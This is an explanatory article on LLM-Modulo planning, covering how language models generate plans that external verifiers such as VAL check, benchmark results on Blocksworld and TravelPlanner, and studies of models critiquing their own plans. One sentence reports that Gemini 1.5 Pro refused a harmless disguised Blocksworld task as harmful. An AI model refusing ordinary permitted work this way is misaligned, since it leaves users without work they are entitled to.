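# LLM-Modulo planning: language models paired with external verifiers, and how much those verifiers must cover

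## Plans, verifiers and the 2024 claim that language models cannot plan

In LLM-Modulo planning, a large language model (LLM) proposes candidate plans and separate programs check them. The system releases a plan only when it passes every required check. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University set out the design in a position paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024). They argued that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves, but that their guesses are good enough to be useful when something more reliable checks them. The name alludes to satisfiability modulo theories, a technique in automated reasoning that pairs a general logic solver with specialised checkers.

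The generator in such a system is the language model, which proposes candidate plans. A verifier, or critic, is a program, simulator or model that accepts or rejects those candidates, and the specification is the set of written requirements it uses to judge them. Most of the ideas behind these terms come from automated planning, a much older branch of AI, and the 2024 claim is based on tests developed in that field.

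### Classical planning and PDDL

The simplest problems in automated planning go by the name of classical planning. There is one agent, it knows the starting situation exactly, and every action has a fixed result. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, write such a problem as a triple $\langle D, I, G \rangle$: a domain $D$ that lists the possible facts and actions, an initial state $I$, and a goal $G$. A state is a set of facts that hold, and any fact missing from the set is false. Each action $a$ has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which consist of facts it makes true (add effects) and facts it makes false (delete effects). If the preconditions of $a$ hold in state $s$, the next state is

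$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a).$$

A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action's preconditions hold when that action is executed and the goal holds at the end.

Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. A PDDL description has two files. The domain file defines the kinds of facts and the actions, using variables instead of particular objects, so it can be reused for any number of tasks. The task file names the objects, the initial state and the goal.

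Blocksworld is the standard toy domain. A hand moves blocks one at a time between a table and the tops of other blocks, and a block is "clear" when nothing sits on it and the hand is not holding it. There are four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up x | x clear, x on table, hand empty | holding x | x clear, x on table, hand empty |
| put-down x | holding x | x clear, x on table, hand empty | holding x |
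| stack x y | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear |
| unstack x y | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty |

Take three blocks. C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table, and the goal is to have A on B. The core of the task file is short:

```
(:objects a b c)
(:init (on c a) (ontable a) (ontable b)
       (clear c) (clear b) (handempty))
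(:goal (on a b))
```

### Checking two plans

The usual tool for checking PDDL plans is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, describe as having grown out of the third International Planning Competition, where the organisers had several thousand plans to judge. VAL does no searching. It starts from the initial state and simulates the plan one action at a time. For the three blocks, a correct plan goes like this:

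| Step | Action | Preconditions, all met | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C A | C on A, C clear, hand empty | holding C; A and B on table and clear |
| 2 | put-down C | holding C | A, B and C on table and clear; hand empty |
| 3 | pick-up A | A clear, A on table, hand empty | holding A; B and C on table and clear |
| 4 | stack A B | holding A, B clear | A on B; B and C on table; A and C clear; hand empty |

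The final state contains the fact "A on B", so the plan is valid.

Without its second action, the plan becomes unstack C A, pick-up A, stack A B. Step 1 runs as before. At step 2, A is clear and on the table, but the hand still holds C, so the precondition "hand empty" fails and the plan is invalid. Most people reading quickly would miss this, because the plan still removes the obstacle and then builds the tower, but VAL can report the failed step and the missing fact. A plan can also satisfy every precondition and still not reach the goal. For example, unstack C A followed by put-down C leaves A on the table, so the error reported is an unmet goal condition.

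VAL's settings determine how much detail it gives about a failed plan. The plainest mode reports only that the plan failed, and a more verbose mode names the failed action. Howey and his coauthors added another mode, for human planners in space operations, that identifies exactly which facts would have to change for a failed precondition to hold. It does not name an action that would change them, because choosing one would require more planning.

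### Sound, complete and partial verifiers

A verifier is sound if it accepts only plans that meet its specification, and complete if it accepts every plan that does. Neither property is enough alone, since a program that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A false positive is a wrong plan that the verifiers accept, and a false negative is a correct plan that they reject. Enough false negatives can leave a solvable problem without an answer. False positives are usually worse, because the user receives a wrong plan that the verifiers have approved.

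Soundness is always relative to a specification. Suppose block B is thin glass and A is heavy. The PDDL files contain nothing about weight, so VAL accepts the four-step plan above, and the glass breaks. VAL is still sound because the plan meets its specification, but for someone who wanted an intact tower, the plan is a false positive. Howey and colleagues note that a proof of a planner's soundness likewise holds only relative to its authors' formulation of what PDDL means. They also list goals that human planners balance but no planning language can express, including political, ambiguous and secret ones. Kambhampati and colleagues also limit their claim, describing a plan that has passed VAL as "guaranteed correct by its model".

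Many useful verifiers do not attempt the whole specification. A partial verifier checks some of the requirements, so its acceptance means only that it has no objection. A program that adds up the cost of a trip can be perfectly sound about the budget and have no information on whether the trains connect. Kambhampati and his coauthors compare this to NASA mission planning, where various critics, human and automated, each clear a plan from their own point of view. Coverage is the term for how much of what can make a plan wrong at least one verifier checks. (In the planning literature the same word often means the number of test problems that a planner solves.)

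The word "complete" can mean different things when applied to different parts of a system. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, follow the usual sense in planning research, where a complete planner finds a plan whenever one exists. Kambhampati's group uses the word in the same way for LLM-Modulo systems, and says their completeness depends on the language model's ability to generate all the candidates that might matter. No verifier can accept a plan that the model never proposes. A single verifier is complete if it produces no false negatives. For a set of verifiers, completeness most naturally means full coverage, with every requirement checked. A gap in coverage leads to false positives, so the system as a whole is sound only if its set of verifiers is complete in this sense. A claim that a system has "complete verification"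 is hard to assess until the reader knows which meaning is intended.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

To check a sixteen-step Blocksworld plan, a program looks up at most three preconditions per action, or 48 facts in all, updates the state sixteen times and compares the result with the goal. The work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the plan. Finding a plan can take far more work. With five blocks, there are up to five possible actions at every step, so there are up to $5^{16}$, or about 150 billion, sequences of sixteen actions. A well-designed planner avoids most of these because they keep returning to the same states, of which there are fewer than a thousand. But the number of states grows very rapidly as blocks are added, and few domains are as easy as Blocksworld, where one can always put every block on the table and build the goal from there.

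Complexity theory makes the contrast between finding and checking a plan precise. Bylander showed in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists in STRIPS, the formalism at the core of PDDL, is PSPACE-complete. This means that a program can decide the question using memory polynomial in the size of the problem, and that every other problem solvable in polynomial memory reduces to it. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE-complete problems take more than polynomial time. However, a program can verify a plan of polynomial length in polynomial time, as *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS$_{1}^{1}$* (2026) notes. Some small planning problems have only exponentially long solutions, and just reading one of those takes exponential time.

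Some kinds of plan are hard to check. In hierarchical planning, a valid plan must also result from breaking down a given high-level task by permitted methods, and the verifier has to establish that such a breakdown exists. *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* shows that this is NP-complete, even when the verifier is given an executable sequence of tasks. Lin, Olz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification*, found the same hardness in a severely restricted special case. Quantities that change continuously make checking difficult for a different reason. For the Mars lander Beagle 2, VAL's developers had to confirm that a battery's charge never dipped below a critical level during an activity. That meant solving differential equations and finding where the resulting curves cross a threshold, and they had to restrict the equations they allowed.

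For classical plans, though, checking is easier than generating, so even an unreliable generator can be useful. If a check takes very little computation, a system can make many wrong guesses as long as one is right. Whether language models themselves are better at checking plans than generating them is a separate question, and Kambhampati's group doubted that they are.

### The evidence behind the 2024 claim

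The group had been testing language models on planning since 2022, with a benchmark that Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues introduced in *PlanBench* (2022). The benchmark was meant to replace anecdotes with mechanical scoring, because people who judge a model's wedding plan tend to give it the benefit of the doubt and can't easily tell planning from recall of other wedding plans. PlanBench states the rules of a domain in the prompt, asks for a plan, converts the reply into PDDL actions by matching it against templates, and checks the result with a plan validator. If the software can't extract a plan from the reply, the reply counts as wrong.

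In the 2023 study, GPT-4 got a single attempt at each problem. The prompt described the domain in English, with or without one solved example. The tests used Blocksworld with three to five blocks, Logistics, in which trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, and Mystery Blocksworld, which is Blocksworld with the names changed. One version of Mystery Blocksworld uses misleading words, so that "pick-up" becomes "attack" and "hand empty" becomes "harmony". In that version, the correct plan for the three blocks above would be "feast C from A, succumb C, attack A, overcome A from B". Another version uses random strings. Renaming makes no difference to a classical planner or to VAL. Drew McDermott had introduced disguised domains to the planning competition in 1998 to expose planners that relied on undisclosed knowledge of the domain.

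| GPT-4, valid plans | One solved example | No example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 206 of 600 | 210 of 600 |
| Logistics | 28 of 200 | 15 of 200 |
| Mystery, misleading words | 26 of 600 | 1 of 600 |
| Mystery, random strings | 12 of 600 | 0 of 600 |

The study's most widely cited result is that, on average, about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without error and reached the goal. But the scores in the table average near 12% only if the disguised domains count equally with the ordinary ones. On ordinary Blocksworld, GPT-4 succeeded about a third of the time. That is still poor for such a small puzzle, given that 39 of 50 people produced a valid plan for a problem drawn from the same set, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible.

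Other prompts and extra training helped little. Asking GPT-4 to write out the state before and after every action raised its score to 214 of 600 on Blocksworld and to 54 of 600, or 9%, on the version with misleading words. Training the older GPT-3 on a thousand solved Blocksworld problems raised its score to about 20%. When the researchers ignored every precondition and delete effect in marking the plans, about 39% of GPT-4's Blocksworld plans still missed the goal, so overlooked preconditions like the one in the three-block example account for only part of the failures.

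The argument rests mostly on the collapse in GPT-4's score when the names were disguised. A system that worked from the stated rules would do equally well whatever the actions were called, so the authors concluded that GPT-4 was matching patterns from its training. One English prompt in the paper's appendix misstates the disguised rules, listing "pain" (the code word for holding a block) among both the facts that "overcome" makes true and the facts it makes false. This error can hardly explain the result, since GPT-4 did no better with random strings, where the printed rules are consistent. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) that giving GPT-4 a dictionary from the disguised names to the ordinary ones raised its score only to 10%. The comparison lacks a human score on the disguised version, which people would presumably also find harder.

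By September 2024 the same three authors had results for ten models without special training in reasoning. Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B did best on ordinary Blocksworld, solving 62.6% of the problems. No model reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld, though Gemini 1.5 Pro has no score there because it refused the request as harmful. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved every problem in both versions, taking about a quarter of a second per problem. The best score on ordinary Blocksworld had nearly doubled since GPT-4, while scores on the disguised version had not improved. This is roughly what one would expect if the newer models had mainly become better at recognising Blocksworld.

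The 2024 claim is out of date as a statement about language models in general. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 much harder problems, while the best classical planner they tested solved 234. With all the names disguised, Gemini solved 231. They still checked all its plans with VAL, because a language model's plans, unlike a classical planner's, are not guaranteed to be valid.

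## How the LLM-Modulo loop works, step by step

In an LLM-Modulo loop, the critics' objections to a rejected plan go into the generator's next prompt, until the critics accept a plan or the attempts run out. Kambhampati and colleagues described the parts in general terms. A fuller account of a working version comes from Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, who belong to the same group and applied the loop to four scheduling tasks, including trip planning. In outline, it runs like this:

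```
spec   = complete(request)        # with the user, once per problem
prompt = instructions + spec + data + output format
repeat up to N times:
    plan = generator(prompt)
    objections = format_critic(plan)
    if there are no objections:
        for each critic:
            objections += critic(translate(plan))
        if no hard critic objected:
            return plan
    prompt = controller(spec, plan, objections)
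return "no plan found"
```

### From a request to a plan that critics can read

The trip requests come from *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 1,225 requests and a closed database of flights, restaurants, attractions and lodgings. Human annotators wrote at least one acceptable plan for every request, so all of them can be solved. Each request also contains all the information the critics need. Real users leave things out, so the position paper adds a step before the loop starts, in which the user fills the gaps in the specification with the language model's help.

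The system then builds a prompt from the request, the relevant database records, a worked example and instructions on the output format. The generator's reply is the first candidate.

Critics usually can't read that reply directly. VAL needs PDDL actions, a budget checker needs a list of purchases, and a scheduling critic might need a timeline. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore attach a translator to each critic that needs one, and suggest using language models as the translators because they are good at changing formats. But if the translator writes down the wrong hotel, the critic will check a different trip from the one proposed. The position paper suggests checking the translation with syntax critics, but they won't catch a wrong hotel in a well-formed file.

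The group's two travel systems handled this differently. In the earlier one, described in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, May 2024), a language model converted a free-form itinerary into JSON, a standard structured text format. In the later one, the generator wrote JSON directly, so the critics read the same text that the system would release. That seems safer wherever the generator can write JSON directly.

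### Hard and soft critics

A hard critic checks whether a plan is correct: whether each action can be carried out, the times fit together, and the money or fuel lasts. VAL is the obvious choice for PDDL problems, but a simulator or a set of unit tests can also be a hard critic. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) uses a similar loop in which the hard critic is a probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates how a set of rules performs in an environment with random events. It evaluates the rules by their worst-case performance.

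Soft critics deal with style and preference, for example whether a robot behaves as an observer would expect. Few people could write a formal test for that, so Kambhampati's group allows language models to serve as soft critics. The group tried GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, as a critic of videos of robots behaving badly. *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024), a set of lecture slides, reports that GPT-4V caught 69% of the undesirable behaviours and that 62% of its criticisms were valid. A hard critic with that record would let nearly a third of the bad plans through, but GPT-4V may still be useful as a source of advice.

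The position paper allows the system to return a plan once all the hard critics accept it. Taken literally, this rule sends a soft critic's advice to the generator only in rounds when at least one hard critic rejects the plan. A designer who wants preferences to count for more has to require approval from some of the soft critics too.

The labels can also be misleading. TravelPlanner divides its 13 scored constraints into five "hard" ones, which are the user's own requests, such as the budget or room type, and eight "commonsense" ones. The commonsense group includes rules that the trip must respect a lodging's minimum number of nights and that everything in the plan must exist in the database, along with a rule against repeating restaurants, which is arguably a matter of taste. The May study turned the whole commonsense group into "style critics". In practice these were hard critics, because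 both travel systems kept looping until every critic approved, so any critic could block a plan.

### Feedback and the controller

Critics differ in how much detail their feedback gives the generator. Binary feedback only signals that the generator should try again. Explanatory feedback identifies one or all of the errors in the rejected plan. Constructive feedback also suggests a repair. The position paper proposes getting constructive feedback from partial planners, which solve a fragment or a simplified version of the problem. In the group's experiments, VAL gave explanatory feedback, naming the failed action and the missing fact. When Gundawar and colleagues compared the options on calendar scheduling, binary feedback did worst, but reporting only the first error worked about as well as reporting them all.

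The controller turns the critics' messages into one backprompt. It can pass on one critic's message at a time in rotation, or have a language model summarise them all. It can also vary the prompt to get a different kind of plan. Gundawar and colleagues used a simpler controller. If the format critic finds an error, the controller sends back only that error and the other critics don't run. Otherwise, it lists all the errors the critics found and appends the list to the original prompt and the latest plan. Their loop stops after ten rounds.

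### One backprompt from TravelPlanner

In an example from Gundawar and colleagues, a traveller wants a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach, from 13 to 15 March 2022, for no more than $1,400. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, proposes a flight arriving at 10:59 on the first day, two attractions, lunch at Exotic India, dinner at Twigly, and lodging called "Cozy Brooklyn Room - Next to Pratt Institute".

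The critics flagged the lodging for breaking the minimum-nights rule and the breakfast on day 3 as "invalid or not in the data provided". Both checks are simple. A program can compare the host's minimum stay with the two nights of a three-day trip, and it can search the restaurant records for the breakfast.

The backprompt repeated the instructions, the worked example, the database records and the request. It then included the rejected plan, the two numbered objections and an instruction to return only a corrected plan in JSON. The printed exchange ends with this backprompt.

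These messages leave most of the repair to the model. The first doesn't give the minimum stay or suggest another room, and the second doesn't specify which of two faults the breakfast has. Fixing one problem can also cause another, since switching rooms to meet the minimum-nights rule may put the plan over budget. Every critic therefore has to check each new plan from scratch, including the requirements that the previous plan met. One variant of the controller deletes a rejected lodging from the records in later prompts so that the model can't choose it again.

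None of the critics objected to a Brooklyn room for a stay in Myrtle Beach, presumably because the benchmark's database lists the room under Myrtle Beach. The worked example in the same prompt similarly places a room in Bushwick, another part of Brooklyn, in Charlotte. The critics were right by their specification, but a real traveller would want to check the room's location before paying.

### Soundness from the critics, completeness from the generator

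Suppose there are $n$ hard critics. Let $A_i$ be the set of plans that critic $i$ accepts, and $S_i$ the set of plans that really meet the requirement it checks. The loop releases a plan only if it belongs to

$$A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \dots \cap A_n.$$

If each critic is sound, $A_i$ lies inside $S_i$, so every released plan meets all $n$ requirements. This guarantee does not depend on the generator and would hold even if the candidates were random, though finding a plan that passes would take a long time. It covers only those $n$ requirements. When Gundawar and colleagues write that their system can never give a wrong answer, they are assuming a complete set of sound verifiers.

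Finding a plan at all is another matter. Let $q_t$ be the probability that candidate $t$ satisfies every hard critic, given that all the earlier candidates failed. The probability that the loop returns a plan within $N$ attempts is

$$1 - \prod_{t=1}^{N} (1 - q_t).$$

If the model never proposes an acceptable plan, every $q_t$ is zero and more attempts won't help. Useful feedback raises $q_t$ from one round to the next, and varied prompts may help when the model is stuck on one idea. Critics that reject good plans lower $q_t$. Because the budget is finite, even a good generator can fail to find a plan that exists. An LLM-Modulo loop can't prove that a problem has no solution, whereas a complete classical planner can do so by searching every reachable state without success.

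### The first case study: GPT-4 and VAL

Valmeekam and colleagues first tested the loop in a 2023 study, before the position paper. They took 50 problems from each of three domains, choosing ones that GPT-4 had already failed with one solved example in the prompt. They checked GPT-4's plans with VAL, translated the error messages into English, and sent them back to GPT-4 for up to 15 rounds.

| Domain | Solved within 15 rounds | Average rounds when solved |
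|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 41 of 50 (82%) | 3.68 |
| Logistics | 35 of 50 (70%) | 3.31 |
| Mystery Blocksworld, misleading words | 5 of 50 (10%) | 7.0 |

The position paper presents these percentages as GPT-4's performance with feedback, but they are success rates on problems that it had already got wrong. If the 50 problems were typical of its failures, the rates over all problems would be higher, at about 88% for Blocksworld, 74% for Logistics and 14% for the disguised version. GPT-4 had solved 34% of the Blocksworld problems at the first attempt. The study did not test how well GPT-4 would do if it simply tried again up to 15 times without being told what was wrong, so some of the gain could come from giving VAL more plans to check rather than from the content of its messages.

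The exchanges in the paper's appendix give some idea of how GPT-4 used the feedback. In one Blocksworld problem, a yellow block sits on a red one, red on orange and orange on blue, and the goal is a tower with red on yellow and yellow on blue. GPT-4 first tried to remove the red block from under the yellow one, and VAL reported that the red block was not clear at step 1. The next two plans failed at step 7 and the three after that at step 9, so the feedback did move the error later in the plan. The fourth plan put all the blocks on the table and then made exactly the right moves in the wrong order, stacking red on yellow before moving yellow onto blue. VAL reported that the yellow block was not clear. Two rounds later, GPT-4 proposed the same ten actions again, with two more at the end.

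In the Mystery Blocksworld example, translated into ordinary Blocksworld terms, A is on B, D is on C, and the goal is to have C on A. Four actions are enough: unstack D from C, put it down, pick up C and stack it on A. GPT-4's sixth plan ended with those four actions, but the four before them put B on top of A, which blocked the last step. VAL correctly reported that A was not clear at step 8. GPT-4 then answered that the problem was impossible and repeated this until the rounds ran out, while VAL kept reporting that the goal was unmet. A constructive critic that tried deleting actions from the sixth plan would have found the solution immediately.

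The printed prompt for this exchange contains the misstated rule about "pain", but the four-action plan works with or without the error. Kambhampati and colleagues attribute the low score to GPT-4's difficulty producing plausible candidate plans for an unfamiliar-looking domain. That fits the argument about completeness, because VAL was as reliable in this domain as in the others, and the loop never returned a wrong plan but rarely returned a plan at all.

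These figures describe a model from 2023. By September 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues had reported a very large improvement on PlanBench from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) then used o1 models as the generator and called the result LRM-Modulo, for "large reasoning model". The paper argued for keeping the verifiers because o1, though a much better generator than its predecessors, still made mistakes and came with no guarantees.

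### Where people come in

Kambhampati and colleagues give people two jobs. An expert works with a language model once per domain to write the description of actions and rules that the hard critics use, then approves it. The end user helps complete the specification for each problem.

People don't take part in the inner loop, where plans and objections go back and forth. One reason is that few users want to inspect fifteen drafts of a plan. The other is the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' unconscious cues. A person who knows the right plan can easily steer a model towards it with hints and then credit the model with the planning. Someone who doesn't know the domain well may instead approve a plan that can't be carried out. An automatic verifier can also give hints, but it gives the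 same ones for every plan with the same fault, and the experimenters can read exactly which hints the model received.

The 2023 study offers a little evidence on how well people check plans. Valmeekam and colleagues asked 49 people to solve a Blocksworld problem unaided and 48 to solve one with a plan suggested by GPT-4. They found no statistically significant difference in accuracy, time or mental effort. Three of the 48 judged a wrong suggestion to be correct, and two of them submitted it as their own answer. The numbers are small, but these errors occurred in Blocksworld, where plans are about as easy to check as in any planning problem.

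### Why not use a solver?

A language model can also work with a solver, a program that finds the plan itself. In the simplest arrangement, the model translates an English request into PDDL and a classical planner produces the plan. Kambhampati and colleagues think this wastes the model's broad knowledge. In his slides, Kambhampati describes a solver as roughly a verifier plus search, and recommends using just the verifier.

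His first argument is that a language model accepts any request, while a planner accepts only problems that fit its input language. Someone has to express the whole problem in that language before the planner can start searching, whereas each critic has to check only its own part of the plan. His second argument is that verifiers are easier to combine than solvers. If one program checks the budget and another checks the timetable, a system can run both and accept only plans that pass both. But if one solver finds the cheapest trip and another finds the trip with the best timetable, they may return different trips, and neither can find a compromise.

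One objection to the loop is that a suitable solver, where one exists, is much more efficient. The position paper concedes this and puts the difference at orders of magnitude. Fast Downward, for example, solved Blocksworld easily, so the case study with VAL demonstrated how the loop works but gave no reason to use it for stacking blocks. A similar objection applies to the scheduling tasks, since Gundawar and colleagues note that they can be written as constraint satisfaction problems, for which solvers have existed for decades.

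The case for the loop is stronger for problems such as planning a space mission or a family holiday, where a program can check some requirements but nobody has managed to write down the others. A planner that can't express all the requirements may be unable to accept the problem as stated, while an LLM-Modulo system can still produce a plan and check the requirements that are checkable. The position paper gives programming as an example of a field where people settled on generating and testing because there was no ready-made solver. However, the critics can't guarantee that a plan meets every requirement a user might ask for.

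Sometimes the verifier needs as much formal description as a solver would. *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (2025) uses an LLM-Modulo setup for robots, with a complete planning system as the verifier. That system requires a formal definition of the whole problem, so the argument from expressiveness no longer applies, and the only reason to use a language model is to make the search faster or more successful.

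A generator can help a solver in that way. In the 2023 study, Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4's flawed plans to LPG, a planner that starts from a draft and repairs it. On Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's drafts, 15.8 from an empty plan and 20.1 from a random one. On Logistics, it averaged 51.3 steps from the drafts and 77.5 from an empty plan. With the disguised names, GPT-4's drafts were no better than an empty plan. All the repaired plans were valid, but in each domain they were longer on average than the plans LPG built from an empty one.

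The 2023 paper also called this arrangement LLM-Modulo, and the name still covers different designs. *SokoBench* (2026), a test based on the puzzle game Sokoban, uses it for a pipeline in which the model only writes the PDDL problem file and a planner such as Fast Downward finds the solution. This is close to the translator role that the position paper argued against. A result reported for "LLM-Modulo" may therefore come from a system whose language model never proposed a plan.

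### The name and the loop's relatives

An example shows the parallel with satisfiability modulo theories. Suppose the formula is "($x > 5$ or $y = 0$) and $x < 3$". A logic solver first treats the three conditions as plain true-or-false statements and might try making $x > 5$ and $x < 3$ both true. An arithmetic checker rejects this, and the logic solver records that the two can't both be true. The solver's next assignment, $y = 0$ and $x < 3$, passes. In LLM-Modulo, the language model replaces the logic solver and the critics replace the arithmetic checker.

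Kambhampati and colleagues say that this technique only loosely inspired the name, and there is an important difference in how the two methods handle rejections. The logic solver adds each rejection as a new rule, so it can't make the same guess again. If it runs out of guesses, that proves the formula has no solution. In LLM-Modulo, a backprompt is only more text for the language model to read, so nothing prevented GPT-4 from repeating ten rejected actions two rounds later.

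The position paper also says that LLM-Modulo resembles two systems from Google DeepMind, FunSearch and AlphaGeometry. FunSearch is closely similar. Its language model writes short programs to solve mathematical problems, and an evaluator runs and scores them. FunSearch's developers likewise stressed that the external evaluator protects the system from the model's false answers. The similarity to AlphaGeometry, which solves olympiad geometry problems, is less obvious. Its language model suggests additional points and lines for the diagram, and a symbolic engine then searches for the proof. The position paper describes this as generating and testing, but later the same year Gundawar and colleagues listed AlphaGeometry among the systems that pair a language model with a solver.

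## Can the language model be its own verifier?

Kambhampati's group doubted that a language model could plan reliably by proposing a plan, checking it for mistakes and trying again. This loop would need neither PDDL files nor VAL, and it could perhaps work if checking a plan is easier than finding one. But the group thought this difference matters only to a system that actually carries out the computation. They thought a language model was doing something closer to approximate retrieval, recalling text that resembles an answer, and they saw no reason why it should recall sound criticism more reliably than sound plans.

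### GPT-4 checking its own answers

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 100 problems from each of four domains: Game of 24, graph colouring, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers using arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player gives each point in a small network one of a few colours, so that no two connected points share a colour. Each domain has an exact checker that needs little compute. The researchers used an algebra library for Game of 24, a short loop over the connections for graph colouring, and VAL for plans in the two Blocksworld domains.

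In the self-critique version, GPT-4 proposed an answer, and a separate prompt asked GPT-4 whether the answer was right and, if not, what was wrong with it. The next prompt included this criticism and the whole history, for up to 15 rounds. Other versions replaced GPT-4's criticism with feedback from the exact checker, at three levels of detail. In the last version, the researchers removed the feedback and history and kept sending the original prompt until the checker accepted an answer.

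| Problems solved, out of 100 | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Self-critique | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound verifier, "wrong" only | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound verifier, first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Sound verifier, all errors | not tested | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Resampling, 15 attempts | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
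| Resampling, 25 attempts | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Most common of 15 answers | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

Self-critique lowered the score in every domain except Blocksworld. To find out why, the researchers separately tested GPT-4's verdicts on a mixture of correct answers, deliberately faulty answers, random answers and answers GPT-4 had generated itself.

| GPT-4's verdicts | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
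|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 213 of 1,029 (20.7%) | 320 of 3,071 (10.4%) |
| Graph colouring | 113 of 118 (95.8%) | 25 of 382 (6.5%) |
| Blocksworld | 24 of 155 (15.5%) | 64 of 345 (18.6%) |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 100 of 103 (97.1%) | 2 of 397 (0.5%) |

In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected nearly every answer it checked. When its first answer was right, it usually rejected that answer, produced worse ones and ran out of rounds. Its approval of a colouring was no evidence that the colouring was correct, since it accepted 4.2% of the correct ones and 6.5% of the wrong ones. Its reported accuracy on colourings was 72.4%, but a program that rejected every colouring would have scored 76.4%.

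Blocksworld was different because GPT-4 seldom rejected its own good plans. In a sample of 100 plans that it had written, it accepted 53 of the 55 correct ones. It also caught 28 of the 45 wrong ones, enough to make another attempt worthwhile. (The paper's overall accuracy figure for Blocksworld, 71.8%, doesn't match its own error counts, which work out at 82.4%.)

GPT-4 was much better at judging whether an answer was correct than at explaining what was wrong with it. Given 100 Blocksworld plans with an action that could not be carried out, it rejected 70 but correctly identified the failed action and the missing precondition in only 8. When checking graph colourings, it typically objected to two unconnected points having the same colour, which is allowed. A generator that follows such feedback may well change parts of its answer that were already correct.

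One result in the paper's appendix complicates its conclusion. When the prompt asked GPT-4 to reason step by step before giving a verdict, its accuracy at checking Game of 24 answers rose from 87% to 98.8%. The self-critique loop then solved 32 problems instead of 3, close to the 38 it solved with the exact checker, although the longer checks used 17 times as many output tokens. The same change did little elsewhere. The loop solved no colouring problems, 53 in Blocksworld and 5 in Mystery Blocksworld. So even GPT-4 could check its own work usefully when the check was simple arithmetic and the prompt made it work through the steps.

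### More guesses or better feedback?

The resampling rows give the comparison missing from the group's 2023 case study with VAL. In Game of 24, making 15 attempts with no feedback raised GPT-4's score by 23 points, compared with 33 points for the best feedback. In colouring, the same method did slightly better than any kind of feedback. Most of the improvement came from making many guesses and having a reliable way to recognise a right one. Guesses alone were not enough, since choosing the most common of 15 answers hardly changed the score (last row of the first table).

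Resampling also uses fewer tokens per attempt, because the prompt doesn't grow with each failure. With 25 attempts, it outperformed every kind of feedback in three of the four domains.

Blocksworld is again the exception. GPT-4 solved 87 of 100 problems when it was told the first error in its plan, against 68 when it was resampled with the same number of attempts, and a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. It solved only 60 when told just that the plan was wrong. So the content of VAL's messages did help in the one planning domain where GPT-4 could make decent guesses. Listing every error worked no better than naming the first, as Gundawar's group also found in calendar scheduling.

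Stechly and his coauthors used the same reasoning against Tree of Thoughts, a method in which the language model rates partial solutions to guide a search. Its developers had reported that it solved 74% of the same Game of 24 problems. Stechly and his coauthors estimated that one such search costs as much as about 150 separate prompts, and they found that 150 plain attempts with an exact checker solved 70%. This kind of comparison assumes that the checker never approves a wrong answer, since otherwise each extra attempt gives it another chance to do so.

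### Blocksworld with better instructions

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) directly challenged these findings in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. They used models from October 2024, none of them reasoning models, and had each criticise its own plans for up to ten rounds. VAL scored the final plans but gave no feedback during the loop. For comparison, they ran the same loop with a validator's feedback in place of the model's.

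| Gemini 1.5 Pro, % solved | No critique | Self-critique | Validator's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3 | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| Logistics | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Logistics, harder version | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 |

For the smaller Blocksworld problems and the disguised ones, the model took a majority vote over five critiques. With a single critique, it scored 85.5% on the smaller problems and 35.2% on the disguised ones. On the smaller problems, self-critique also raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o's from 42.8% to 64.2%. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, did not improve on Blocksworld.

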